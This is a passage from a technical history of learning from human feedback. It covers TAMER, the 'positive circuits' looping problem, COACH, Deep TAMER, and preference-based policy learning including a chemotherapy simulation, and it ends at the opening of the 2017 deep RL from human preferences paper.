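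The assumption was wrong, because people used the reward to steer the robot's next action as well as to judge its last one. For example, someone might reward the robot when it was near a bowl to tell it to pick the bowl up, but an ordinary learning algorithm would treat this as praise for whatever the robot had just done. People also changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave teachers a separate way to offer guidance, the robot learned better.

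Their other main finding was that people praise much more than they punish. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) cites figures from the fullest account of the kitchen experiments. In the first quarter of training, when the robot was generally at its worst, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments. Over all the sessions, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Knox and Stone found the same bias in their own records, where 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers were working with Tetris-playing agents that could not clear ten lines a game.

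### TAMER step by step

Peter Stone, who had worked on Cobot, supervised Bradley Knox's doctoral work at the University of Texas at Austin. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, proposed a different way to use human reward. A TAMER agent learns to predict how the trainer would rate each possible action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

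The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The computer records each press as a number *h*, such as +1 or −1. When the trainer presses neither key, the agent learns nothing from that moment. The trainer might be content, inattentive or absent.

The agent must then work out which action the signal refers to. This is easy in Tetris, where a piece takes more than a second to place, but harder in the mountain car task, where the car acts about every 150 milliseconds and acts again before anyone can react. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore divided each signal among several recent actions, according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. For the mountain car, they assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.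 The most recent action gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted to it so soon. The one before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

The agent then updates its model of the trainer. In both experiments this was a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, except that the features φ(s, a) describe an action as well as a state. The predicted human reward is

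$$\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot \varphi(s,a)$$

After each signal, the agent compares its prediction with what the trainer did and moves the weights a small way towards the right answer:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot \bar{\varphi})\,\bar{\varphi}$$

Here α is the step size and φ̄ is the average of the recent actions' features, weighted by each action's share of the credit. The update is ordinary regression, done one example at a time. Newer signals gradually override older ones, which is useful because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves.

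Suppose a simplified Tetris agent uses only two features, the number of holes a placement adds to the pile and the number of rows it adds to the pile's height. Both weights start at zero. The agent drops a piece that creates two holes and makes the pile one row taller, and the trainer presses the disapproval key. If α is 0.1, the weight on holes becomes −0.2 and the weight on height becomes −0.1. For the next piece, the agent can either create one hole without adding height or add one row without creating a hole. It predicts −0.2 for the hole and −0.1 for the extra row, so it adds the row. The real agent used 22 features, including the height of every column.

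Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Most reinforcement learning agents must sometimes act at random to discover better actions, but Knox and Stone found that TAMER did well without this. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries.

The agent never sees the game's score, so only the trainer's approval defines the task. In their 2008 paper on Tetris, Knox and Stone write, "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct." They define correctness this way so that the trainer does not have to program a reward function, though a moral philosopher would find the definition odd.

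### Why TAMER looks only one step ahead

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes future rewards into account because rewards often arrive late, as they did for the thermostat in the cold room. A person watching the thermostat would approve as soon as the heater came on. Knox and Stone argued that the agent doesn't need to consider the consequences because the trainer already has, so TAMER sets the discount factor γ to zero.

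Treating praise as ordinary reward can also do real harm. Imagine a corridor with two squares, X and Y, and a goal just beyond Y where the task ends. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away from it, which seems a sensible way to teach. An agent that starts in X and walks straight to the goal collects two rewards of +1. An agent that walks back and forth between X and Y collects +1, −0.5, +1, −0.5 and so on for as long as it likes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two policies are worth

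$$V_{\text{straight}} = 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, \qquad V_{\text{loop}} = \frac{1 - 0.5 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 25.4$$

The agent will therefore pace up and down forever, although the trainer disapproves of every step back. A TAMER agent compares only +1 with −0.5 at Y, so it walks to the goal. In this corridor, looping is the better policy when the discount factor is above about 0.82.

Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem and showed that it occurs with real trainers. They took the models of 19 people's judgements that TAMER had learned in the mountain car task and used each as an ordinary reward function. All 19 produced the worst possible performance with no discounting, and 18 did with a discount factor of 0.99. These agents never climbed the hill, but they collected more predicted praise than agents that did.

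The 19 people had been teaching an agent that looked only one step ahead, and might have taught a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore recruited new trainers online to teach a simulated robot frog, Kermitbot, to find water in a small maze, and varied the agent's discount factor between groups. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The trainers tried to adapt. Everyone who taught the one-step agent gave more praise than punishment, while most of those who taught the most far-sighted agents gave more punishment. One trainer, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, complained that only the punishment key worked.

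The results also explained why designers of agents trained with human reward had all made them unusually short-sighted, a pattern nobody seems to have noticed before. Designers of ordinary reinforcement learning agents rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but Cobot's was 0.7 and the kitchen robot's was 0.75.

Knox and Stone also found that an agent can look further ahead if reaching the goal sends it back to the start instead of ending the task, because success then no longer stops the praise. In the corridor, an agent that repeatedly walks to the goal then earns +1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards total 100, far more than the loop earns. In the maze, this change let people successfully train agents with that discount factor.

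A far-sighted agent has the advantage of learning where the goal is. If something blocks its usual path, it can look for another, while a one-step agent has learned only which moves the trainer likes and needs new instruction. But the far-sighted version worked only when the agent could recalculate the value of every square in the maze many times a second. With more limited planning, which harder tasks would require, the praise again caused trouble. Knox and Stone therefore recommended looking one step ahead for practical uses at the time.

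RLHF for language models is usually a one-step problem too. TAMER's model of the trainer has the same function as a reward model, but it learns from separate judgements of approval instead of comparisons.

### What TAMER achieved

The main test in 2008 was Tetris. Nine people trained agents to play it. Five of the trainers had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no background in computer science. The agents cleared 65.89 lines on average in their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer.

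| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the others, but the best of them eventually played thousands of times better. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The figure of three games also leaves out some of the human effort, since each person had practised on two earlier agents before training the one that produced the results. According to the instructions that Knox and Stone read to the trainers without a computing background, practice took about ten minutes and the experiment about 15.

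In the mountain car task, 19 people trained agents for 20 attempts each. On average, the agents beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone had tuned to learn quickly. Over the first five attempts, they also beat a version tuned for longer training, and after that the two performed about equally. The agents with the worst trainers did somewhat worse than this second version. The four trainers without a computing background did at least as well as the other 15, which supports the claim that anyone can use the method, though four is a very small sample.

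These results suggested using human feedback early and a programmed reward later. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) described human feedback as rich but flawed and programmed reward as poor but flawless. A chess program rewarded only for winning learns nothing about its opening moves until the game ends, but the reward always matches the result. A human teacher can comment on every move, but may be mistaken or bored. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining the two signals, and several worked better than using either signal alone.

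In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) later applied TAMER to a physical robot, teaching it several behaviours without changing the algorithm. They found that a physical robot makes it harder for the trainer to see what the learner is doing, a problem that hardly arises in Tetris.

### COACH and feedback that depends on progress

TAMER assumes that a trainer's judgement of an action depends on the action and the situation. The trainer's standards may drift, so the agent gives more weight to recent signals. Another group of researchers came to think that TAMER was wrong about what feedback means.

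*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) treats feedback as a message whose meaning depends on how the person teaches, rather than as a number to predict. Some trainers praise good actions and ignore bad ones, while others punish bad actions and ignore good ones. Silence from the first kind of trainer suggests that the agent has made a mistake, and silence from the second suggests that it has done well, but TAMER ignores silence in both cases.

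In 2017 James MacGlashan and several of the same colleagues introduced COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Their experiments showed that people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner has been behaving. A dog owner may praise a puppy for turning towards a ball, then stop once the puppy can fetch.

COACH therefore treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action is better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. Reinforcement learning already had a name for this quantity, the advantage:

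$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here Q is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* and then follows its current policy π, and V is the expected return if it follows π from the start. Suppose turning towards the ball is worth 5. If the puppy's current behaviour is worth 4 on average, turning has an advantage of +1 and deserves praise. Once training has raised the average to 7, turning has an advantage of −2 if its value is still 5. TAMER would try to fit a single prediction to both judgements, while COACH's model of feedback predicts that they will differ.

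Its learning rule comes from a family of algorithms called actor-critic methods, in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates whether they turned out better or worse than expected. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. If π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and *f* is the trainer's feedback, the rule is

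$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely in that situation and negative feedback makes it less likely. COACH works without a model of the trainer, so the agent cannot predict feedback on actions that the trainer has never judged. If the feedback follows the advantage, the algorithm converges on a policy that small changes cannot improve, though a very different policy might be better. MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

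This interpretation explains some of the earlier puzzles. When an agent is already doing as well as its trainer wants, its usual action has an advantage of zero, so the trainer has no reason to give feedback. That would account for the satisfied users who stopped rewarding Cobot, and perhaps for the Tetris trainers who gave up after five games. It fits less well with the constant praise given to agents that were hopeless at Tetris. Those trainers may have been encouraging the agent, as people do with a struggling child.

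### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER depended on hand-chosen features, such as column heights. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich, Lawhern and Stone, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network that learns from the images on the screen. Such a network normally needs far more examples than one person can supply. *Deep TAMER* reduced the number by first training part of the network to compress game images, which requires no human feedback, and by storing each of the trainer's signals so that the agent could learn from it repeatedly.

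They tested the method on the Atari game Bowling, which was difficult even for the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. After 15 minutes of feedback from a person, the agent played better than humans. Bowling suits the method because a trainer can see whether the ball is heading for the pins well before the game awards any points.

Deep TAMER is related to the paper by Christiano and colleagues but appeared three months after it, in September 2017, so it could not have been one of its sources. The TAMER papers of 2008 and 2009 are early enough to have been sources.

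### Motives, reference lists and careers

The recurring motive of the TAMER papers is to let people who cannot program teach machines. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) begins with the needs of non-technical users. In his 2012 doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward*, Knox predicts that robots will enter daily life and have to understand what their owners want, although most owners will not know how to program.

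Another aim was to reduce the losses caused by trial and error. Knox and Stone's 2009 paper warns that a car should not learn to drive by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians. This is the closest their early papers come to a moral concern, but the paper uses it as an example of a damaging mistake, in a discussion that also covers financial investment. Their 2008 paper notes that some goals, such as driving fast while avoiding obstacles, are hard to write as a reward. Abbeel and Ng had the same reason for learning rewards from demonstrations.

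Wallach hoped that theories of children's moral development would inspire machines that learn to be good, whereas Knox and Stone looked to animal training. They took the word "shaping" from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who used it to mean rewarding successively closer approximations to the desired behaviour. They also cited earlier work on robotic and simulated dogs that learned tricks by clicker training. A short Robohub profile, *Brad Knox*, describes the research as "somewhat like animal training" and adds that Knox tries out the techniques on his own dog. Isbell and colleagues did use the language of upbringing, calling Cobot's most dedicated trainers its "parents", but these parents taught it which topics and word games they enjoyed.

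The reference lists are consistent with the stated motives. The TAMER papers of 2008 and 2009 have 18 references each, and the 2014 article has 31. They cover reinforcement learning, robotics, earlier agents that learn from people, and some psychology, including a textbook on animal learning. None of the three cites a work of machine ethics. Any one paper would be weak evidence, because a short paper about Tetris has little reason to discuss moral philosophy, but the consistency over six years makes it less likely that machine ethics was an important influence that the papers omitted by accident.

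The same lists do show that Knox and Stone drew on inverse reinforcement learning. Both early papers cite Abbeel and Ng and use their notation for a task without a reward function. The 2009 and 2014 papers also cite Ng, Harada and Russell's work on changing a reward function, and the 2014 article credits it with an earlier discussion of looping behaviour. This is descent in the strict sense, since Knox and Stone took specific ideas from named papers.

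Cobot is very unlikely to have drawn on machine ethics, since its learning experiment began in the same year that Allen, Varner and Zinser published their paper.

The researchers had close ties to one another. Stone worked on Cobot, TAMER and Deep TAMER. Knox visited Breazeal's group at MIT in 2011 and joined it after finishing his doctorate. Isbell and Thomaz later published together on agents that learn from human teachers. Matthew Taylor, who worked on COACH, had been Stone's doctoral student. An idea could easily have passed between these projects without a citation, but none of these ties involves Allen, Wallach or the Andersons.

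The association that held the 2005 machine ethics symposium also held one in 2009 on agents that learn from human teachers, where Knox, Fasel and Stone presented their paper. It runs many such meetings on unrelated subjects, so this shows very little about influence. COACH provides a more substantial connection, because two of its authors, MacGlashan and Michael Littman, had co-written a paper on ethical decision-making the year before.

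Knox also has a later link to AI safety. MATS's *Brad Knox* lists him as a mentor in its programme, which trains researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI, and describes his earlier research as a study of the human side of reinforcement learning.

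## Preference-based policy learning: comparisons in place of numbers

The COACH experiments of 2017 suggested that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. Several years earlier, researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning had begun asking people directly for relative judgements, between either two behaviours or two possible actions. A person making comparisons doesn't have to keep a steady standard of approval.

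Two European groups presented the idea at the same conference in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag of Université Paris-Sud trained a simulated robot from rankings of its demonstrations. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues from the German universities of Marburg and Darmstadt trained programs from comparisons between single actions. Neither paper cites the other, so the groups almost certainly worked independently.

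### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose a doctor ranks three outcomes of a treatment, with a cure first, survival with some of the tumour left second, and death last. Any three scores in that order fit the ranking, such as 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. If the doctor could simply pick an outcome, the difference between these sets wouldn't matter, because the cure scores highest in both.

The choice of scores matters when outcomes depend on chance. A cautious treatment might always leave the patient alive with some tumour, while a drastic one cures half of all patients and kills the rest. If cure, survival with a tumour and death score 10, 9 and 0, the cautious treatment is worth 9 and the drastic one 5 on average. If they score 10, 1 and 0, the cautious treatment is worth 1 and the drastic one is still worth 5. Both sets of scores fit the doctor's ranking of outcomes, so the ranking alone can't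 determine which treatment is better.

The doctor could settle this case by comparing the two treatments directly. A doctor who prefers the cautious one must rate survival with a tumour more than halfway up the scale from death to cure, and comparing treatments with other odds would narrow down that rating. But comparisons can't show whether the preferred treatment is good, since both may be terrible.

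In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), a longer version of the German group's paper, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues asked how far policies can be compared without any scores. They relied on stochastic dominance, in which one policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that outcome or a better one. A treatment that cures 60% of patients and leaves the other 40% alive with some tumour dominates the cautious treatment. Neither the cautious nor the drastic treatment dominates the other, so the theory doesn't rank them.

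They also allowed for outcomes that a person cannot rank. If one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and another leaves the patient less ill from the drugs, a doctor may decline to call either better. That is different from calling them equally good, and no single numerical scale can express it.

### Training a robot that nobody can imitate

The Paris group wanted to train swarms, which are large groups of small and possibly unreliable robots. An engineer usually knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, so it is hard to write a reward for the individual robot. Akrour and colleagues compared this to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony completes a task. Demonstrations are also difficult, because a person can hardly take a robot's place in the swarm. The group wanted to avoid simulators too, because simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation as it grows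 and misses the small manufacturing differences between robots. An expert can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

Training repeats four steps. The robot first runs a policy and records the readings of its eight infra-red sensors and two motors at every moment. A clustering program sorts similar readings into groups, and the demonstration is represented as a list μ of the share of time the readings fell into each group. This means nobody has to choose meaningful features, such as the distance to a target, whereas Abbeel and Ng chose such features for their driving simulator.

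The expert then places the new demonstration in a ranking of all the earlier ones. From this ranking the robot fits a weight for each group of readings, and the score of a demonstration is *w* · μ. The weights solve

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum \xi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\mu_i - w\cdot\mu_j \ge 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

for every pair in which the expert prefers demonstration *i* to demonstration *j*. In words, the robot looks for the smallest weights that put each preferred demonstration at least one point ahead. Each ξ measures how far the weights fall short on one pair, and C sets the price of falling short.

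Finally, the robot makes random changes to its policy, a small neural network with 121 weights, and tries out the variants. It shows the expert the one with the highest sum of fitted score and novelty bonus. Without the bonus, nothing would favor exploration, because any group of readings the robot has not yet encountered has a weight of zero. In the main experiment, the robot tried 70 variants between questions to the expert.

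A robot with only two groups of readings, "wall nearby" and "open floor", shows how the fitting works and how it can fail. In one attempt the robot spends 80% of its time near a wall and 20% in the open. In another it spends 30% near a wall and 70% in the open, and the expert prefers this attempt. The smallest weights that score the preferred attempt at least 1 point higher are −1 for walls and +1 for open floor, which give the attempts scores of −0.6 and 0.4. But the expert may have preferred the second attempt because the robot got further through a maze, and may not care about open floor at all. Even then, a robot that stayed in the middle of a room would get the highest possible score, 1.

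If the robot demonstrates this, the expert will rank it below the attempt that made progress. No weights then fit both rankings, because the earlier one requires open floor to have a higher weight than walls and the new one requires the opposite. More comparisons won't help, because the robot's description of its own behaviour leaves out what the expert cares about. The robot needs finer groups of readings, and the real experiments used as many as about 1,000.

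Akrour and colleagues tested the method in a maze where places far from the walls looked alike to the robot's sensors. The robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations. A version that made random changes and relied on the expert to judge every one needed 140. In a test where two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the fitted score made learning about ten times faster. But on a grid of 16 squares, a robot that looked only for novelty found a solution sooner, in about 20 steps instead of 30.

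### Choosing what to ask

Watching thirty-nine demonstrations from start to finish is a lot to ask of a person. In *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tried to choose more useful demonstrations. The expert now only had to say whether each new demonstration was better than the best so far.

Many sets of weights fit a handful of rankings, and APRIL takes all of them into account. For a candidate demonstration *u*, it estimates the average score of whichever attempt the expert will end up preferring:

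$$\text{EUS}(u) = E_w\left[\max(w\cdot u,\; w\cdot u_{\text{best}})\right]$$

Suppose the best attempt so far is worth 4, and two theories of the expert's taste are equally likely. A safe candidate is worth 4.5 under both. A risky candidate is worth 6 under one theory and 0 under the other, so its average is 3. But the expert will keep the old attempt if the risky one turns out worse, so the average after the choice is (6 + 4)/2, or 5. That is higher than the safe candidate's 4.5, so the robot should demonstrate the risky one. The exact calculation is too slow in practice, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it.

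The APRIL paper compared its method with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in seven rounds on the mountain car task and two in a simulation of cancer treatment, but only because it had that demonstration. APRIL caught up after 15 comparisons in both tasks.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also published in 2012, made each question easier to answer. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who wrote it at Oregon State University, objected that the Paris method needs long demonstrations and an expert who can judge the whole performance. Their expert compares two short clips that begin in the same state. Most clips were 10 or 20 steps long, and the bicycle clips, at 300 steps, still lasted only a few seconds.

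Their method also has a different target. It assumes that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like it. If *d* is the expected distance between a clip and what the ideal policy would have done from the same starting point, the probability of preferring clip *i* to clip *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_j - d_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how erratic the expert is. Two equally distant clips give a probability of 50%. If clip *i* is closer by one unit and σ is 1, the probability is about 84%. Starting from a broad guess about the ideal policy, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every candidate after each answer. In practice it works with a random sample of candidates.

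To choose a question, the program can draw two candidate policies from this distribution and look for a starting state in which they behave very differently. It can also estimate how much each possible question would change the whole distribution and ask the one expected to change it most, but this is slower. In the mountain car task, 50 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 500 random ones, most of which showed clips too similar to tell apart. Careful selection hardly helped with the bicycle, or with a simulated gymnast for which about 25 random questions were enough.

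The expert that answered these questions was a program, not a person. It compared clips using a nearly ideal policy, which the researchers had designed by hand, and the distance measure that the learner assumed. The results show that the method works if people judge clips this way, but not that people do. The Paris group's benchmark tests also used programs as experts. In the maze, for example, the program chose whichever robot got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The TAMER experiments, by contrast, had used human trainers.

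In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues paid more attention to human error. They assumed that the expert always picks the better of two demonstrations when the gap in quality is larger than some margin δ, and makes mistakes more often as the gap shrinks below δ. If the gap is half of δ, the expert picks the better demonstration 75% of the time. The robot doesn't know δ, so it averages over a range of values.

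In the simulations, a robot that underestimated the expert's competence unexpectedly caused the expert to make more mistakes. It gave the answers less weight and learned more slowly, so it kept showing poor demonstrations that were hard to tell apart. Akrour and colleagues concluded that the early questions matter most, because poor demonstrations lead to unreliable answers, which lead to more poor demonstrations.

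The numbers of judgements that the methods needed are as follows.

| Work | Task | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Maze | 39, each against all earlier attempts |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain car | 15 |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Cancer treatment | 15 |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain car | About 50 |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 |
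| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Riding a bicycle | 15 |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Grid of 25 squares | 30 |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Humanoid robot reaching a pose | 10 or 24, depending on difficulty |

The figure of two is so low because the program had already learned how the cart and pole move from 33,000 recorded steps before it asked anything, so it only had to find out what the expert wanted. Even so, these experiments took very little human effort compared with the tens of thousands of prompts used to train InstructGPT. The tasks were also small, with policies that had at most a few hundred adjustable numbers.

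### Ranking actions without a score

The Paris group fitted a score to whole demonstrations, while the German group ranked the actions available in each state. They adapted an existing method that trains a policy from simulated trials. In that method, a program takes a sample state, tries each action, follows its current policy from there, and averages the returns. If one action is significantly better than all the others, that state and action become a training example for the next policy. If two actions tie for first place, the program discards its results for that state, even if both clearly beat the rest.

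Cheng and colleagues kept these discarded comparisons. They used label ranking, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to order a fixed set of labels for each new case. Here the case is the state and the labels are the actions. Their version trains a separate model for every pair of actions, so three actions need three models and 17 actions need 136.

Suppose a program balancing a pole on a cart can push the cart left, push it right or do nothing. For the current state, one model estimates a 70% chance that pushing left is better than doing nothing, another a 60% chance that right is better than left, and a third an 80% chance that right is better than doing nothing. Adding up each action's probabilities gives 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 for left, 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for right, and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for doing nothing. The program pushes right, and left ranks second.

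The extra comparisons mattered most when there were many similar actions. As the number of actions in two standard tasks, the pole and the mountain car, rose from 3 to 17, the older method succeeded less often, while the new one's success rate stayed roughly steady. But the comparisons in these tests came from numerical rewards, and no expert was involved. Wilson and colleagues criticized this, which is fair for these two tasks but less so for the cancer example that followed.

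Chess better illustrates the feedback people actually give. Fürnkranz and colleagues pointed to databases of games in which commentators mark a blunder with "??" and an excellent move with "!!", and use other symbols to show which side has the better position. Commentators don't say how many more games a player would win from a position marked as better. The marks for moves and positions also mean different things, since a brilliant move may only save a player from immediate defeat. The 2012 algorithm could not yet use these databases because it had to generate its own comparisons by playing on from each position.

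Researchers still distinguish between learning a score and learning only an order. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes preference-based reinforcement learning as more robust than RLHF, because RLHF relies on a learned reward model. By this standard, the Paris method is closer to RLHF than the German method is, since the Paris method learns a score from comparisons and then searches for behaviour that scores well.

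### Putting a number on a patient's death

The German group's example of an arbitrary reward came from medicine. In 2009 Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng had used ordinary reinforcement learning to plan chemotherapy for simulated patients. They had to combine tumour size, the harm done by the drugs and the patient's possible death into one reward. This took four thresholds and eight scores, and they gave death a reward of −60. They noticed that such choices strongly influenced the results.

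In the simulation, a patient has a tumour of size *S* and a level of toxicity *X*, which measures how ill the drugs have made them. Each month the program chooses a dose *D* between 0 and 1. As long as some tumour remains,

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + 0.15\max(X_t, X_0) - 1.2\,(D_t - 0.5)$$
$$X_{t+1} = X_t + 0.1\max(S_t, S_0) + 1.2\,(D_t - 0.5)$$

If a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and toxicity of 0.5, a month on the highest dose, 1.0, shrinks the tumour to 0.975 and raises toxicity to 1.25. On the lowest dose in the experiment, 0.1, the tumour grows to 2.055 and toxicity falls to 0.17. The risk of death depends on the sum of the two, which is 2.225 either way, so the patient has about a 16% chance of dying that month on either dose, and the choice is between a larger tumour and higher toxicity.

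Cheng and colleagues argued that a numerical reward for such a choice will always be open to debate, so they did without one. They ranked a treatment that the patient survives above one that the patient doesn't. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both final tumour size and peak toxicity. Otherwise, the two are incomparable. The two doses above would therefore be incomparable if treatment stopped after a month.

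Fürnkranz and colleagues trained their program on 1,000 simulated patients over six months and tested it on 200 more. No random mixture of the four fixed doses did better than the learned policy on both tumour size and toxicity. They also reported that patients on the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than patients on any fixed dose or on random doses.

Using comparisons in place of numbers still involved a moral judgement. To compare two doses, the program simulated ten pairs of treatments and preferred the dose that won significantly more often. A death therefore counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly larger tumour with equal toxicity. A dose that did slightly better in nine pairs and killed the patient in the tenth would win by nine to one. The rule also treats death in the first month and death in the sixth as incomparable, so five more months of life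 do not improve a dose's result.

The nine-to-one case is probably rare in this simulation, because the risk of death rises with both tumour size and toxicity, so a dose that reduces both is usually safer. A higher dose normally shrinks the tumour but increases toxicity, so most pairs of survivors should be incomparable, and the result should depend mainly on which patients died. That may be why the learned policy had such a low death rate. In a disease where the treatment that usually works best also carries a small risk of sudden death, the same rule could favour the dangerous treatment.

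The Paris group used the same simulation for APRIL but reintroduced a numerical score. Their simulated expert preferred whichever treatment had the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. It would rate the two doses in the example as equal, because the sum gives a unit of tumour size the same weight as a unit of toxicity. Akrour and colleagues chose this rule to make the experiment reproducible and offered no medical or moral reason for it.

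Weighing a risk of death against the suffering that treatment causes is a familiar problem in medical ethics and health economics, and machine ethicists, including the Andersons, had already written about medical dilemmas. Neither research group cites any of this work, and the only medical source in their papers is the article by Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng. The German group took the reward of −60 as evidence that numerical feedback can be artificial, and proposed a different kind of feedback. They saw that the number was contestable, but they didn't ask who should settle the matter or whether the patient should have a say.

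### Reference lists and careers

The two 2011 papers have 29 and 17 references, *APRIL* has 32, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's paper has 17. None of the cited works is about ethics. The 2012 journal article is a better test because it has more than 80 references and a long review of related work. The closest it comes to moral philosophy is qualitative decision theory, which studies choice without exact probabilities or utilities. *Programming by Feedback* cites Knox, Stone and Breazeal's work on TAMER but nothing from machine ethics.

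The same lists show where the methods came from. The Paris group fitted its scores with a ranking program by Thorsten Joachims, whose work on learning from comparisons was also used in search engines. APRIL's rule for choosing demonstrations came from Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier's research on recommending products. Another source was a system by Eric Brochu and colleagues that helped people find the right look for a computer-generated image by choosing between examples. The German group adapted label-ranking methods that its members had published in 2008. By 2012 both groups had cited Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning, and the Paris group presented its method as a variant of inverse reinforcement learning that needs less from the expert.

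Preference-based policy learning used some technical terms that can sound moral. Akrour and colleagues called the fitted score an embedded "system of values", and Sebag (2013) gave a talk titled *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*. These values are weights on sensor readings, and the teacher's mistakes are errors in ranking. In another talk, *Machine learning and the expert in the loop*, Sebag (2014) quoted Alan Turing's 1950 essay on machine intelligence, which describes educating a machine through rewards and punishments. Anyone in machine ethics who imagined bringing up a well-behaved robot could have found the idea in the same essay.

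The researchers were all computer scientists or worked in computing departments. Their funding came from a European project on robot swarms, French and German research agencies, and the US Office of Naval Research. Members of the two European groups later worked together. Akrour did his doctorate with Sebag and Schoenauer, then spent more than six years at Darmstadt, where he worked with Jan Peters and Gerhard Neumann (Akrour 2024, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*). In 2017 Christian Wirth, Akrour, Neumann and Fürnkranz published a survey of preference-based reinforcement learning, the same year that Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep networks.

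The Paris group's first reference list does include one name connected to machine ethics, that of Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist who later became well known for his work on ethical robots. But Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag cite a paper he wrote with Wenguo Liu about how a swarm of robots can forage efficiently.

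## The 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

The preference-based methods of 2011 to 2014 trained small policies on small tasks, usually with a program in the role of the expert. Meanwhile, other researchers were training large neural networks to play Atari games from screen images. This deep reinforcement learning needed a reward function to score hundreds or thousands of hours of play, more than any person could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained such networks while people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

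"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals that are easy to recognise but hard to express as a function of a robot's sensor readings. The method had to work when nobody could demonstrate the task, and people without expertise had to be able to use it without spending much time.

### Three processes at once

The system has two main parts, both neural networks. One is the policy. The other is a reward model, which gives a number r̂(o, a) to each pair of an observation *o* and an action *a*. Three processes keep them up to date:

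1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who says which is better.
3. Another program adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

The processes run asynchronously, so none waits for the others to finish. The reward therefore keeps changing while the agent learns to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that work well with a changing reward, including an actor-critic method for the Atari games.

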